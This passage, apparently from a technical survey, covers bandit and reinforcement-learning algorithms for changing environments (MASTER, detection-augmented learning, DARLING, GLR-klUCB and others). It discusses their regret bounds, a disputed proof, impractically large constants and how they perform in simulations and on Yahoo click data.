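If the base learner's regret in a fixed environment is of order $c\sqrt t$, Wei and Luo's theorem gives MASTER a regret of order $c\sqrt{(S+1)T}$, up to logarithms, without knowledge of S. In the table, $X$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions:

| Problem | Base learner | Regret with S changes, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with K arms | UCB | $\sqrt{K(S+1)T}$ |
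| Bandit with rewards linear in $d$ features | OFUL | $d\sqrt{(S+1)T}$ |
| Episodic MDP | Q-UCB | $\sqrt{H^5XA(S+1)T}$ |
| Episodic MDP, linear in $d$ features | LSVI-UCB | $\sqrt{d^3H^4(S+1)T}$ |

The theorem also gives a bound of order $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ when the changes have total size B, and MASTER achieves the better of the two bounds. Earlier methods for MDPs needed more information than MASTER. *Near-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Episodic MDPs* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lets both rewards and transitions vary, within limits on their total variation. According to Wei and Luo, methods with fixed restart periods, windows or discount factors achieve at best a bound of order $S^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in such problems, even when S is known.

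If the MDP has no episodes, the base learner's regret bound also depends on how long the learner might need to get from one state to another. MASTER uses that regret bound to set the margins in its tests, so it achieves the same rates only if it is given an upper bound on this travel time, or else S or B. Without any of the three, its regret has an extra term of order $T^{3/4}$.

All these bounds are in dispute. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, report an error in the lemma that bounds how long MASTER waits for a copy of the right length to start. The lemma assumes that each possible start occurs independently with a fixed probability. But it covers only rounds before the block ends, and when the block ends depends on which starts occur. They doubt that the proof is easy to repair.

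The objection does not seem to fully support that conclusion. Whether a block lasts until round $t$ depends only on earlier rounds, which the toss for a copy starting in round $t$ does not influence, so the toss's probability should be unaffected. Another event in the lemma does depend on that toss, through the estimate in round $t$, but shifting the event by one round may fix this. Without a published correction, the bounds are best treated as unconfirmed.

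### Why the tests don't fire

The practical objection is older and easier to check. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, compared the margins in the two tests with the largest values that the rewards allow. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an average reward can't exceed the ceiling by more than 1. For a copy of length $n$, the margin in the first test is

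$$54\,(\log_2T+1)\,\log(T/\delta)\,\rho(n),$$

where δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail. The most favourable case is a copy that runs for the whole horizon, with $\rho(n)=1/\sqrt n$ and δ close to 1. Even then the test can fire only if

$$54\,(\log_2T+1)\,\log T\;\le\;\sqrt T .$$

For 10,000 rounds the margin is 71, so the average reward would have to exceed the ceiling by 71 times its maximum possible value. The inequality first holds at about 1.24 billion rounds. The second test's margin is one third as large, and it could in principle fire from about 80 million rounds.

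Realistic cases are worse, as the threshold is 143 billion rounds with the $\rho$ that Wei and Luo derive for a two-armed bandit. Arm 2's improvement to 0.7 can raise the average reward to only 0.2 above the ceiling, so the first test would need about 61 billion rounds even with the most favourable $\rho$. The regret bound is not useful at these horizons either, because it exceeds $T$ until $T$ reaches about $4\times10^{14}$. For MDPs, *DARLING* gives a minimum of more than $10^{19}$ episodes.

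When its tests never detect a change, MASTER still starts fresh copies at random and begins each new block from scratch, so it behaves like a learner that restarts at random times. A user could lower the tests' margins, but the theorem would no longer apply. MASTER's constants, like those of AdSwitch and Mengxiao Zhang's algorithm, are so large that its guarantee is useless in practice, but the same tests might still work with smaller margins.

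### Adding a detector to any bandit learner

Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Is All You Need*, proposed a wrapper that tests the rewards of individual actions. It uses the forced exploration, detectors and restarts of M-UCB and GLR-klUCB, but works with almost any bandit algorithm. The algorithm needs only a regret bound for fixed environments and doesn't have to supply an estimate like $\tilde f_t$, so the wrapper can use Thompson sampling, for example.

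In October 2026, Gerogiannis and colleagues extended the method, now called detection-augmented learning, to more kinds of bandit. If $R(n)$ is the base learner's regret over $n$ rounds in a fixed environment and $N$ is the number of probed actions, the total regret in a problem without contexts is, up to logarithms and the size of the gaps, at most of order

$$(S+1)\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{S+1}\right)+\sqrt{N(S+1)T}.$$

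The first term is the worst-case loss of a learner that knows the change times, which occurs when the stretches between changes are equally long. The second term covers probes and delays. Like AdSwitch, the wrapper doesn't need S, because it probes more often after each restart.

The theorem requires every change to noticeably shift the mean reward of at least one probed action, so the choice of probes matters. Suppose a website shows three headlines at a time and records only the total number of clicks. A gain for one headline can cancel a loss for another, so showing every headline once isn't enough. The site must try enough different combinations that any change would alter at least one total. If the arms are prices on a continuous scale, the spacing of the probed prices limits which changes the detector can find. With contexts, the wrapper also has to wait for visitors in each context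 it probes. If a context applies to one visitor in 100, collecting the evidence takes about 100 times as many rounds.

Changes must also be far enough apart for the detectors to collect enough rewards before and after each one. This condition is much stricter in the 2026 theorem than it looks. In the two-armed example, a natural choice of constant in the 2025 version forces one play of each arm about every 47 rounds, roughly the same as GLR-klUCB. The 2026 version divides the exploration rate by a higher power of log T, so it would force one play of each arm about every 24,000 rounds, which is more than twice the horizon. By a rough calculation, the 2026 theorem covers an improvement of arm 2 at the midpoint only if the horizon is at least about a trillion rounds.

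In theory, then, the newer wrapper is no more practical than MASTER. Its advantage is that its detectors can work with far less data than the proof requires. In the version that Gerogiannis and colleagues run on problems with finitely many actions, the detectors also use the rewards from the learner's own choices, which the theorem doesn't cover.

| | MASTER | Detection-augmented learning |
|---|---|---|
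| Base learner must supply | a regret bound and an estimate of the best reward | a regret bound |
| Tests for changes in | the rewards of the policies the learner follows | the mean reward of each probed action |
| Conditions on the changes | none | large enough and far enough apart |
| Can restart after | a rise in the best reward or a fall in the learner's own | any detectable change in a probed action |
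| Scope | bandits and MDPs | bandits, with a separate version for MDPs |

If changes are rare and large, the detector is the better choice. If they are close together or very small, only MASTER has a guarantee, and it holds only over horizons too long to reach in practice.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also tried to make the probes more efficient. Instead of following a fixed order, they play every probe once per block and then use the remaining probes mainly on the actions with the strongest evidence of a change. In a problem with linear rewards and a million rounds, this cut the average detection delay from about 7,500 rounds to 3,300 and the regret by 13%. Over 50,000 rounds, regret was about the same with either rule.

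### When the available actions differ from round to round

MASTER's ceiling is valid only if the best available reward stays constant when the environment does not change. In online advertising, the eligible ads vary by visitor, so the best reward rises and falls even in a fixed environment. Wei and Luo's result for linear rewards therefore assumes a fixed set of actions. They suggest that changing sets could be handled by testing the learner's coefficient estimates instead of the rewards.

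*Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* takes a simpler route, without any tests. It restarts a base learner every $n$ rounds and treats the drift within each block as if it were a slight error in the linear model. Some linear bandit algorithms tolerate such errors. If the model is never wrong by more than ε, they lose about $\sqrt n+n\varepsilon$ in a block, ignoring the number of features. Let $P$ be the total distance the coefficients move over the horizon. The error in each block is at most the movement within it, so the total regret is about

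$$\frac{T}{\sqrt n}+nP .$$

As with scheduled restarts under a variation budget, the best block length balances the two terms, which gives a regret of order $P^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. This wrapper doesn't need MASTER's estimate or a detector, but choosing the block length requires knowing $P$. If $P$ is unknown, a bandit-over-bandit layer can choose the block length, with the usual increase in regret.

### Changes in places the learner rarely visits

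A bandit learner can play any arm at any time, but a learner in an MDP may first have to reach the right state. Suppose a courier passes five junctions on every delivery, with two roads at each, and a closed bridge reopens at the end of one particular sequence of roads. A courier who picks roads at random reaches the bridge on average once in 32 deliveries. If detecting the change takes 27 visits, just as detecting the change in arm 2 took 27 observations, the courier needs about 860 deliveries. With 20 junctions, reaching the bridge even once takes about a million deliveries on average.

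The change may also affect the transitions rather than the rewards. A new toll lowers the reward for taking a road, while a reopened bridge changes where the road leads, and the benefit may come several steps later. *DARLING*, which adapts detection-augmented learning to MDPs, therefore tests for both kinds of change. In occasional probing episodes, it picks every action at random. For each combination of state, action and step, it uses one detector to monitor the rewards and another for each possible next state to monitor how often that state follows. With 10 states, two actions and five steps, it needs 100 detectors for rewards and 1,000 for transitions. An alarm from any of them restarts the learner.

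Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that, with a suitable base learner, the regret of this method is of order

$$\sqrt{XAH^3ST}$$

up to logarithms, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The rate resembles the one for bandits. Each of the $XAH$ combinations plays the part of an arm, and one wrong choice can lose up to H in reward. Like the similar lower bound by Huang and colleagues for bandits, this one applies even to a learner that knows when the changes come.

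The upper bound requires well-separated changes and a minimum probability of reaching every state at every step when actions are random. The hard problems used in the lower bound don't meet the second condition, because the learner needs several steps to reach some of their states. The two bounds therefore have the same order but apply to different sets of problems. For MDPs with infinitely many states and a linear structure, the second condition is stronger. At each step, some $d$ state-action pairs must each have a probability of at least $1/(2d)$ when the learner acts at random, so their total probability is at least half.

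The probing schedule is also very sparse at ordinary horizons. For the MDP with 10 states and 50,000 episodes, the theorem's formula gives one probing episode in about 5,200 before the first restart, or roughly ten in total. On average, each combination of state, action and step would be probed only once in every two such runs. MASTER needs no condition on how easily random actions reach a state. A fresh copy of Q-UCB favors actions it has rarely tried, which can be far more efficient than choosing actions at random.

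### The cost of recomputing a plan

A learner that knows exactly what has changed still has to work out how to respond. In a bandit problem, it only has to compare the arms again. In an MDP, a state's value is the total reward the learner can expect from there on if it acts optimally, so a change in one place can affect the value of many states. For example, closing a bridge lengthens journeys from every part of the city where the best route used to cross it.

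Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) prove in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* that, in the worst case, updating the values after a change to the reward or transition probabilities of a single state-action pair can take almost as many computing steps as there are states. Their proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, the widely accepted conjecture that, roughly, no algorithm for certain logic puzzles is much faster than trying every possible solution. Updating the values is considerably easier when the change only adds a new action in some state. One plausible reason is that a new action can only raise values, whereas changing an existing one can also lower them.

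This computation time is separate from regret, since it would remain even if the learner were told of every change. It matters because practical problems can have an enormous number of states. *Detection Is All You Need* cites the result as a reason to restart. If a small correction can take almost as long as going through every state, a learner that continually adjusts its old plan may save little computation over one that restarts.

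## Which methods do best in experiments?

In simulations with a few large changes, two simple methods, UCB with a sliding window and UCB restarted by a change detector, usually lose the least reward. AdSwitch and MASTER, whose theorems hold under much weaker assumptions about the changes, do far worse at the horizons that researchers have tried. However, many of the simulated changes are easy to detect, and plain UCB sometimes beats the methods designed for changing rewards.

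### An early benchmark

In 2008, Garivier and Moulines compared UCB with sliding-window UCB, discounted UCB and EXP3.S in a 10,000-round simulation with three arms. Arm 1 is the best, with a mean reward of 0.5, except from round 3,000 to round 5,000, when arm 3's mean jumps from 0.4 to 0.9. They tuned every method except UCB using the horizon and the number of changes. The sliding-window and discounted versions performed almost equally well, and both wasted much less time than EXP3.S and UCB.

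UCB reacts much more slowly to arm 3's fall than to its rise, according to a calculation that ignores chance fluctuations. By round 3,000, UCB has played arm 3 only about 210 times and tries it about once every 40 rounds. It therefore tries the arm again soon after the rise, and each new reward raises the arm's average enough to keep UCB playing it. By round 5,000, UCB has played arm 3 nearly 2,200 times, with an average reward of 0.85. After the fall, this average declines so slowly that it is still about 0.54 at the end of the run. UCB would therefore stay on arm 3 for all 5,000 remaining rounds and lose about 500 in total reward. The sliding-window learner used only the last 1,214 rounds, so outdated rewards could mislead it for at most that long, a loss of about 121.

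Garivier and Moulines also tested a smooth change, in which one arm's reward probability moved in waves between 0.1 and 0.9 while the other's stayed at 0.5. The sliding-window and discounted versions again had the lowest regret.

### Detectors against sliding windows

Besson and colleagues made a broader comparison, using two problems with three arms and four evenly spaced changes. In one problem a single arm changes each time, and the smallest change is 0.3. In the other all arms change together, and the smallest change, measured by the arm that moves most, is 0.2. They replaced UCB with the stronger klUCB in every algorithm that contained it, and used the settings that each algorithm's own paper recommends, with a similar amount of forced exploration for all the detectors. Only GLR-klUCB and AdSwitch had to work without the number of changes. The average regrets were as follows:

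| Algorithm | One arm changes: T = 5,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | All arms change: T = 5,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| klUCB, restarted at the true change times | 59 | 84 | 114 | 65 | 95 | 127 |
| klUCB without adaptation | 270 | 998 | 4,769 | 162 | 541 | 2,425 |
| EXP3.S | 379 | 870 | 2,125 | 304 | 662 | 1,587 |
| Sliding window | 186 | 465 | 1,269 | 182 | 457 | 1,258 |
| Discounting | 216 | 581 | 1,731 | 218 | 591 | 1,787 |
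| M-UCB's detector, w = 800 | 280 | 623 | 1,811 | 333 | 1,237 | 7,726 |
| CUSUM detector, ε = 0.1 | 280 | 646 | 1,776 | 238 | 520 | 1,249 |
| GLR-klUCB | 199 | 460 | 1,420 | 209 | 443 | 989 |
| AdSwitch | 1,339 | – | – | 1,418 | – | – |

These are averages over 1,000 runs, except for the longest horizon (100 runs) and AdSwitch (50 runs). GLR-klUCB and the sliding window perform about equally well when one arm changes at a time, and GLR-klUCB does better on the longer horizons when all arms change. But at T = 20,000 even the best method loses about five times as much as a learner that knows the change times, and at T = 100,000 it loses about eight to eleven times as much.

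Regret grew roughly as the theory predicts. Regret of order √(T log T) should grow by a factor of 5.2 between the shortest and the longest horizon. When all arms changed, GLR-klUCB's regret grew by a factor of 4.7, and it restarted exactly four times per run on the longer horizons. When one arm changed at a time, it restarted only two or three times and its regret grew by a factor of 7.1. Cao and colleagues ran M-UCB on thousands of simulated problems and found that regret, divided by √T, grew roughly like the number of stationary stretches to the power 0.55 and the number of arms to the power 0.53, close to the predicted square roots.

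M-UCB's detector failed on the second problem because its threshold was too high. With a window of 800 rewards and T = 100,000, the averages of the window's two halves must differ by about 0.25 to raise an alarm, but some of the changes are as small as 0.2. The algorithm restarted 0.4 times per run on average and lost three times as much as klUCB without adaptation. With a window of 200, the required difference is about 0.5, and the algorithm never restarted. Forced exploration probably added to the loss, because it gives every arm many old rewards, which slow the learner's reaction when there is no restart.

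CUSUM instead restarted too often. With its smallest detectable change set to 0.05, it restarted 28 times on the first problem and 38 times on the second over 100,000 rounds, although there were only four changes. On these problems, its regret was still about half that of klUCB without adaptation, which never restarts.

None of these runs satisfies the conditions of GLR-klUCB's theorem. By Besson and colleagues' formula, the first problem would need a horizon of roughly ten million rounds or more. The good results at 5,000 rounds are therefore evidence that the algorithm can perform well even where the theorem doesn't apply.

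### How much forced exploration pays off

Two hand-made problems may happen to suit a particular algorithm, so Besson and colleagues also generated at least 2,000 random problems with five arms, 20,000 rounds and up to six changes. At each change, every arm had a 50% chance of moving, by between 0.05 and 0.3. They ran the detectors with the recommended amount of forced exploration, half of it and a tenth of it:

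| Algorithm | Recommended exploration | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| klUCB without adaptation | 515 | 515 | 515 |
| Sliding window | 826 | 826 | 826 |
| M-UCB's detector | 1,070 | 716 | 415 |
| CUSUM detector | 973 | 640 | 347 |
| GLR-klUCB | 611 | 404 | 252 |

With the recommended settings, every adaptive method did worse than klUCB. Besson and colleagues suggest that in some of the random problems the best arm never changes, so exploration brings no benefit there. The recommended exploration rate, which comes from a worst-case bound, is also high, at about 12% of all rounds for the M-UCB and CUSUM detectors. Using a tenth of the recommended rate cut GLR-klUCB's regret by more than half.

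The last column is not quite fair to the sliding window, whose length stayed at the recommended value of about 360 rounds. A longer window would probably have helped it, just as less exploration helped the detectors.

Li and colleagues also found that less exploration helps. Their main simulation has 100 runs of 20,000 rounds, with four changes in each run. M-UCB with diminishing exploration, which probes less and less often until the next alarm, had the lowest regret of the methods they tested, although it wasn't given the number of changes. It kept its advantage when the 20,000 rounds were split into 100 short stretches. Constant exploration, tuned for that many changes, used a large share of the rounds and still didn't detect the changes reliably.

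### Most simulated changes are visible

The main simulation by Li and colleagues is much easier than the problem of a hidden improvement. The mean rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 rotate among the arms so that the best arm falls from 0.8 to 0.2 at every change. This drop appears in the rewards the learner is already collecting. With the usual threshold and their window of 200 rewards, M-UCB's detector requires a difference of about 0.47 between the mean rewards in the window's two halves. It can detect the best arm's fall after about 78 plays, but it can't normally detect the other arms' rises of 0.3. Forced exploration therefore helps little in this simulation, and a schedule that reduces it is bound to look good.

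The same is true of the much larger study that Gerogiannis and colleagues published in October 2026. They tested detection-augmented learning, which adds a detector and forced exploration to an existing bandit algorithm, on nine kinds of bandit problem with 50,000 rounds and 15 runs each. Changes came at random intervals with no minimum length, and about 9, 76 or 660 were expected per run. Their method had the lowest regret throughout. Its lead shrank as changes became more frequent, because the detectors missed more of them.

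In this study, each change redraws or reshuffles the mean rewards at random, so the action that was best before usually becomes mediocre. The learner also hardly explores. In the linear problems, the recommended formula makes it play each of ten probe actions once at the start, and then not again for about 165,000 rounds unless there is a restart. In these runs the detectors also monitor the rewards of the learner's own choices, and they rely almost entirely on those. The results show that this works well when changes affect the action the learner is playing, but they provide little evidence about how well it works when an action improves while the learner isn't playing it.

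The closest test of that case is Besson and colleagues' problem in which one arm changes at a time. On that problem, GLR-klUCB detected only about half of the changes on most horizons, and a sliding-window method performed just as well.

Detecting more changes doesn't always reduce regret. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared probing actions in a fixed order with directing probes towards the actions with the strongest evidence of change. With directed probes, the learner detected 6.3 of 9.3 changes on average over 50,000 rounds, up from 5.1, and the mean delay fell from 1,624 rounds to 1,030. But regret was slightly higher, at 3,083 compared with 3,055.

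### AdSwitch and MASTER

At T = 5,000, AdSwitch lost about seven times as much as GLR-klUCB on both of Besson and colleagues' problems, and five to nine times as much as klUCB without adaptation. This fits the earlier calculation that AdSwitch, with its published constants, spends most of a short horizon playing the arms in turn. AdSwitch is also so slow that Besson and colleagues had to skip most of its tests to run it. Li and colleagues couldn't finish simulations of AdSwitch or META beyond 20,000 rounds.

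MASTER is easier to run, but it did worse in two comparisons. Li and colleagues compared it with M-UCB plus diminishing exploration in three settings: 20,000 rounds with 4 changes, 20,000 rounds with 49 changes, and 40,000 rounds with 4 changes. MASTER had clearly higher regret and took longer to compute in all three. In *Detection Is All You Need*, Gerogiannis and colleagues tested MASTER and their own wrapper with the same base learner on three kinds of bandit problem, using 50,000 rounds and 30 runs. Their wrapper performed much better.

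These comparisons don't really test MASTER's method of detecting changes, because its alarms can't go off at these horizons. The experimenters also set looser alarm thresholds for their own detectors. For 1,000 observations and T = 50,000, the GLR detector in the October 2026 experiments raises an alarm when its statistic reaches about 16, while the formula used in the 2025 theory gives a threshold of about 66 for the same false-alarm setting. MASTER kept its published margins, and nobody in these studies tried lowering them to a practical level.

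In the 2025 study, Gerogiannis and colleagues also treated the other baselines unevenly. They tuned ADA-OPKB for the best performance on the test problems, but set WeightUCB by its published formula, which requires knowing how much the environment will change. Detectors for normally distributed rewards also need the noise level as an input, which experimenters know when they simulate data but the learner has to estimate on real data.

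### Click logs and other real data

Yahoo's records of which news articles its visitors clicked on are the most common source of real data. Cao and colleagues calculated the click rates of six articles for every half-day over five days. They ignored changes in click rate of less than 0.01, which left nine stationary stretches in 432,000 rounds. Over 100 runs, M-UCB's regret was about 50% lower than that of the adversarial algorithms EXP3 and EXP3.S, and about 60% lower than that of sliding-window UCB, discounted UCB and SHIFTBAND, which is also adversarial.

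This result is weak evidence for change detection, because M-UCB's detector can hardly ever have raised an alarm. With Cao and colleagues' settings, an alarm requires the two halves of an 800-reward window to differ by about 107 clicks. All the changes in click rate were below 0.1, so a single change adds fewer than 40 clicks to the difference. M-UCB must therefore have behaved almost exactly like UCB with some forced exploration, but they didn't compare it with plain UCB.

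A more likely explanation is that the competitors forgot too much past data. The recommended sliding window for this problem is about 1,670 rounds, or roughly 280 per article if the learner plays them equally. The uncertainty bonus is then about 0.12, which is larger than any of the changes in click rate, so the learner can hardly tell the articles apart. The formula for the window depends on the horizon and the number of changes, but not on how small the differences between the arms are.

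Li and colleagues also used Yahoo data with six arms and nine stretches, but multiplied the click rates by ten to make the arms easier to distinguish. Diminishing exploration did at least as well as constant exploration. The scaling also makes changes much easier to detect. When a click rate rises from 4% to 5%, each view adds about 0.0012 to the evidence for the change, so CUSUM with a threshold of 9.21 needs around 7,600 views to detect it. After scaling, the same rise is from 40% to 50%, and CUSUM needs only about 450 views.

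Forced exploration seems unnecessary for some real news data. Besson and colleagues describe tests by Seznec and colleagues on nine twelve-hour periods of Yahoo data, during which click rates mostly fell. GLR-klUCB without forced exploration did about as well as RAW-UCB, which was designed for falling rewards, and much better than EXP3.S.

The October 2026 study has the widest range of real data, with nine benchmarks and 15 runs on each. The benchmarks include choosing among 11 settings of a computer processor, 50 volatile stocks, 13 classes of COVID-19 treatment and 190 actions whose rewards depend on correlations in sensor data. Detection-augmented learning was the best or about level with the best on every benchmark. Some of the data are partly artificial, since Gerogiannis and colleagues inserted the change times into advertising data from the company Criteo and added noise to one set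 of stock prices to make the problem harder.

### When rewards drift

Detectors also do surprisingly well when change is gradual. In both studies by Gerogiannis and colleagues, detection-augmented learning beat methods designed for gradual change when the coefficients moved steadily from one value to another over 50,000 rounds.

In an experiment to find out when detection-augmented learning stops working, the coefficients took a small random step in every round, and the maximum step size was varied. WeightUCB, which gives older rewards less weight, was given the true amount of variation in each run. With the smallest steps, it still lost 7.3 times as much as detection-augmented learning in one type of problem and 3.4 times as much in another. With larger steps the gap closed, and WeightUCB did better in two of the three types.

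Gerogiannis and colleagues explain that very slow drift is hard to distinguish from noise over a short period, so a learner that treats the environment as fixed makes only small errors until the drift has accumulated. It can then restart. If the drift is fast, the learner's estimates go out of date before the detector has enough evidence, so steadily forgetting old data works better.
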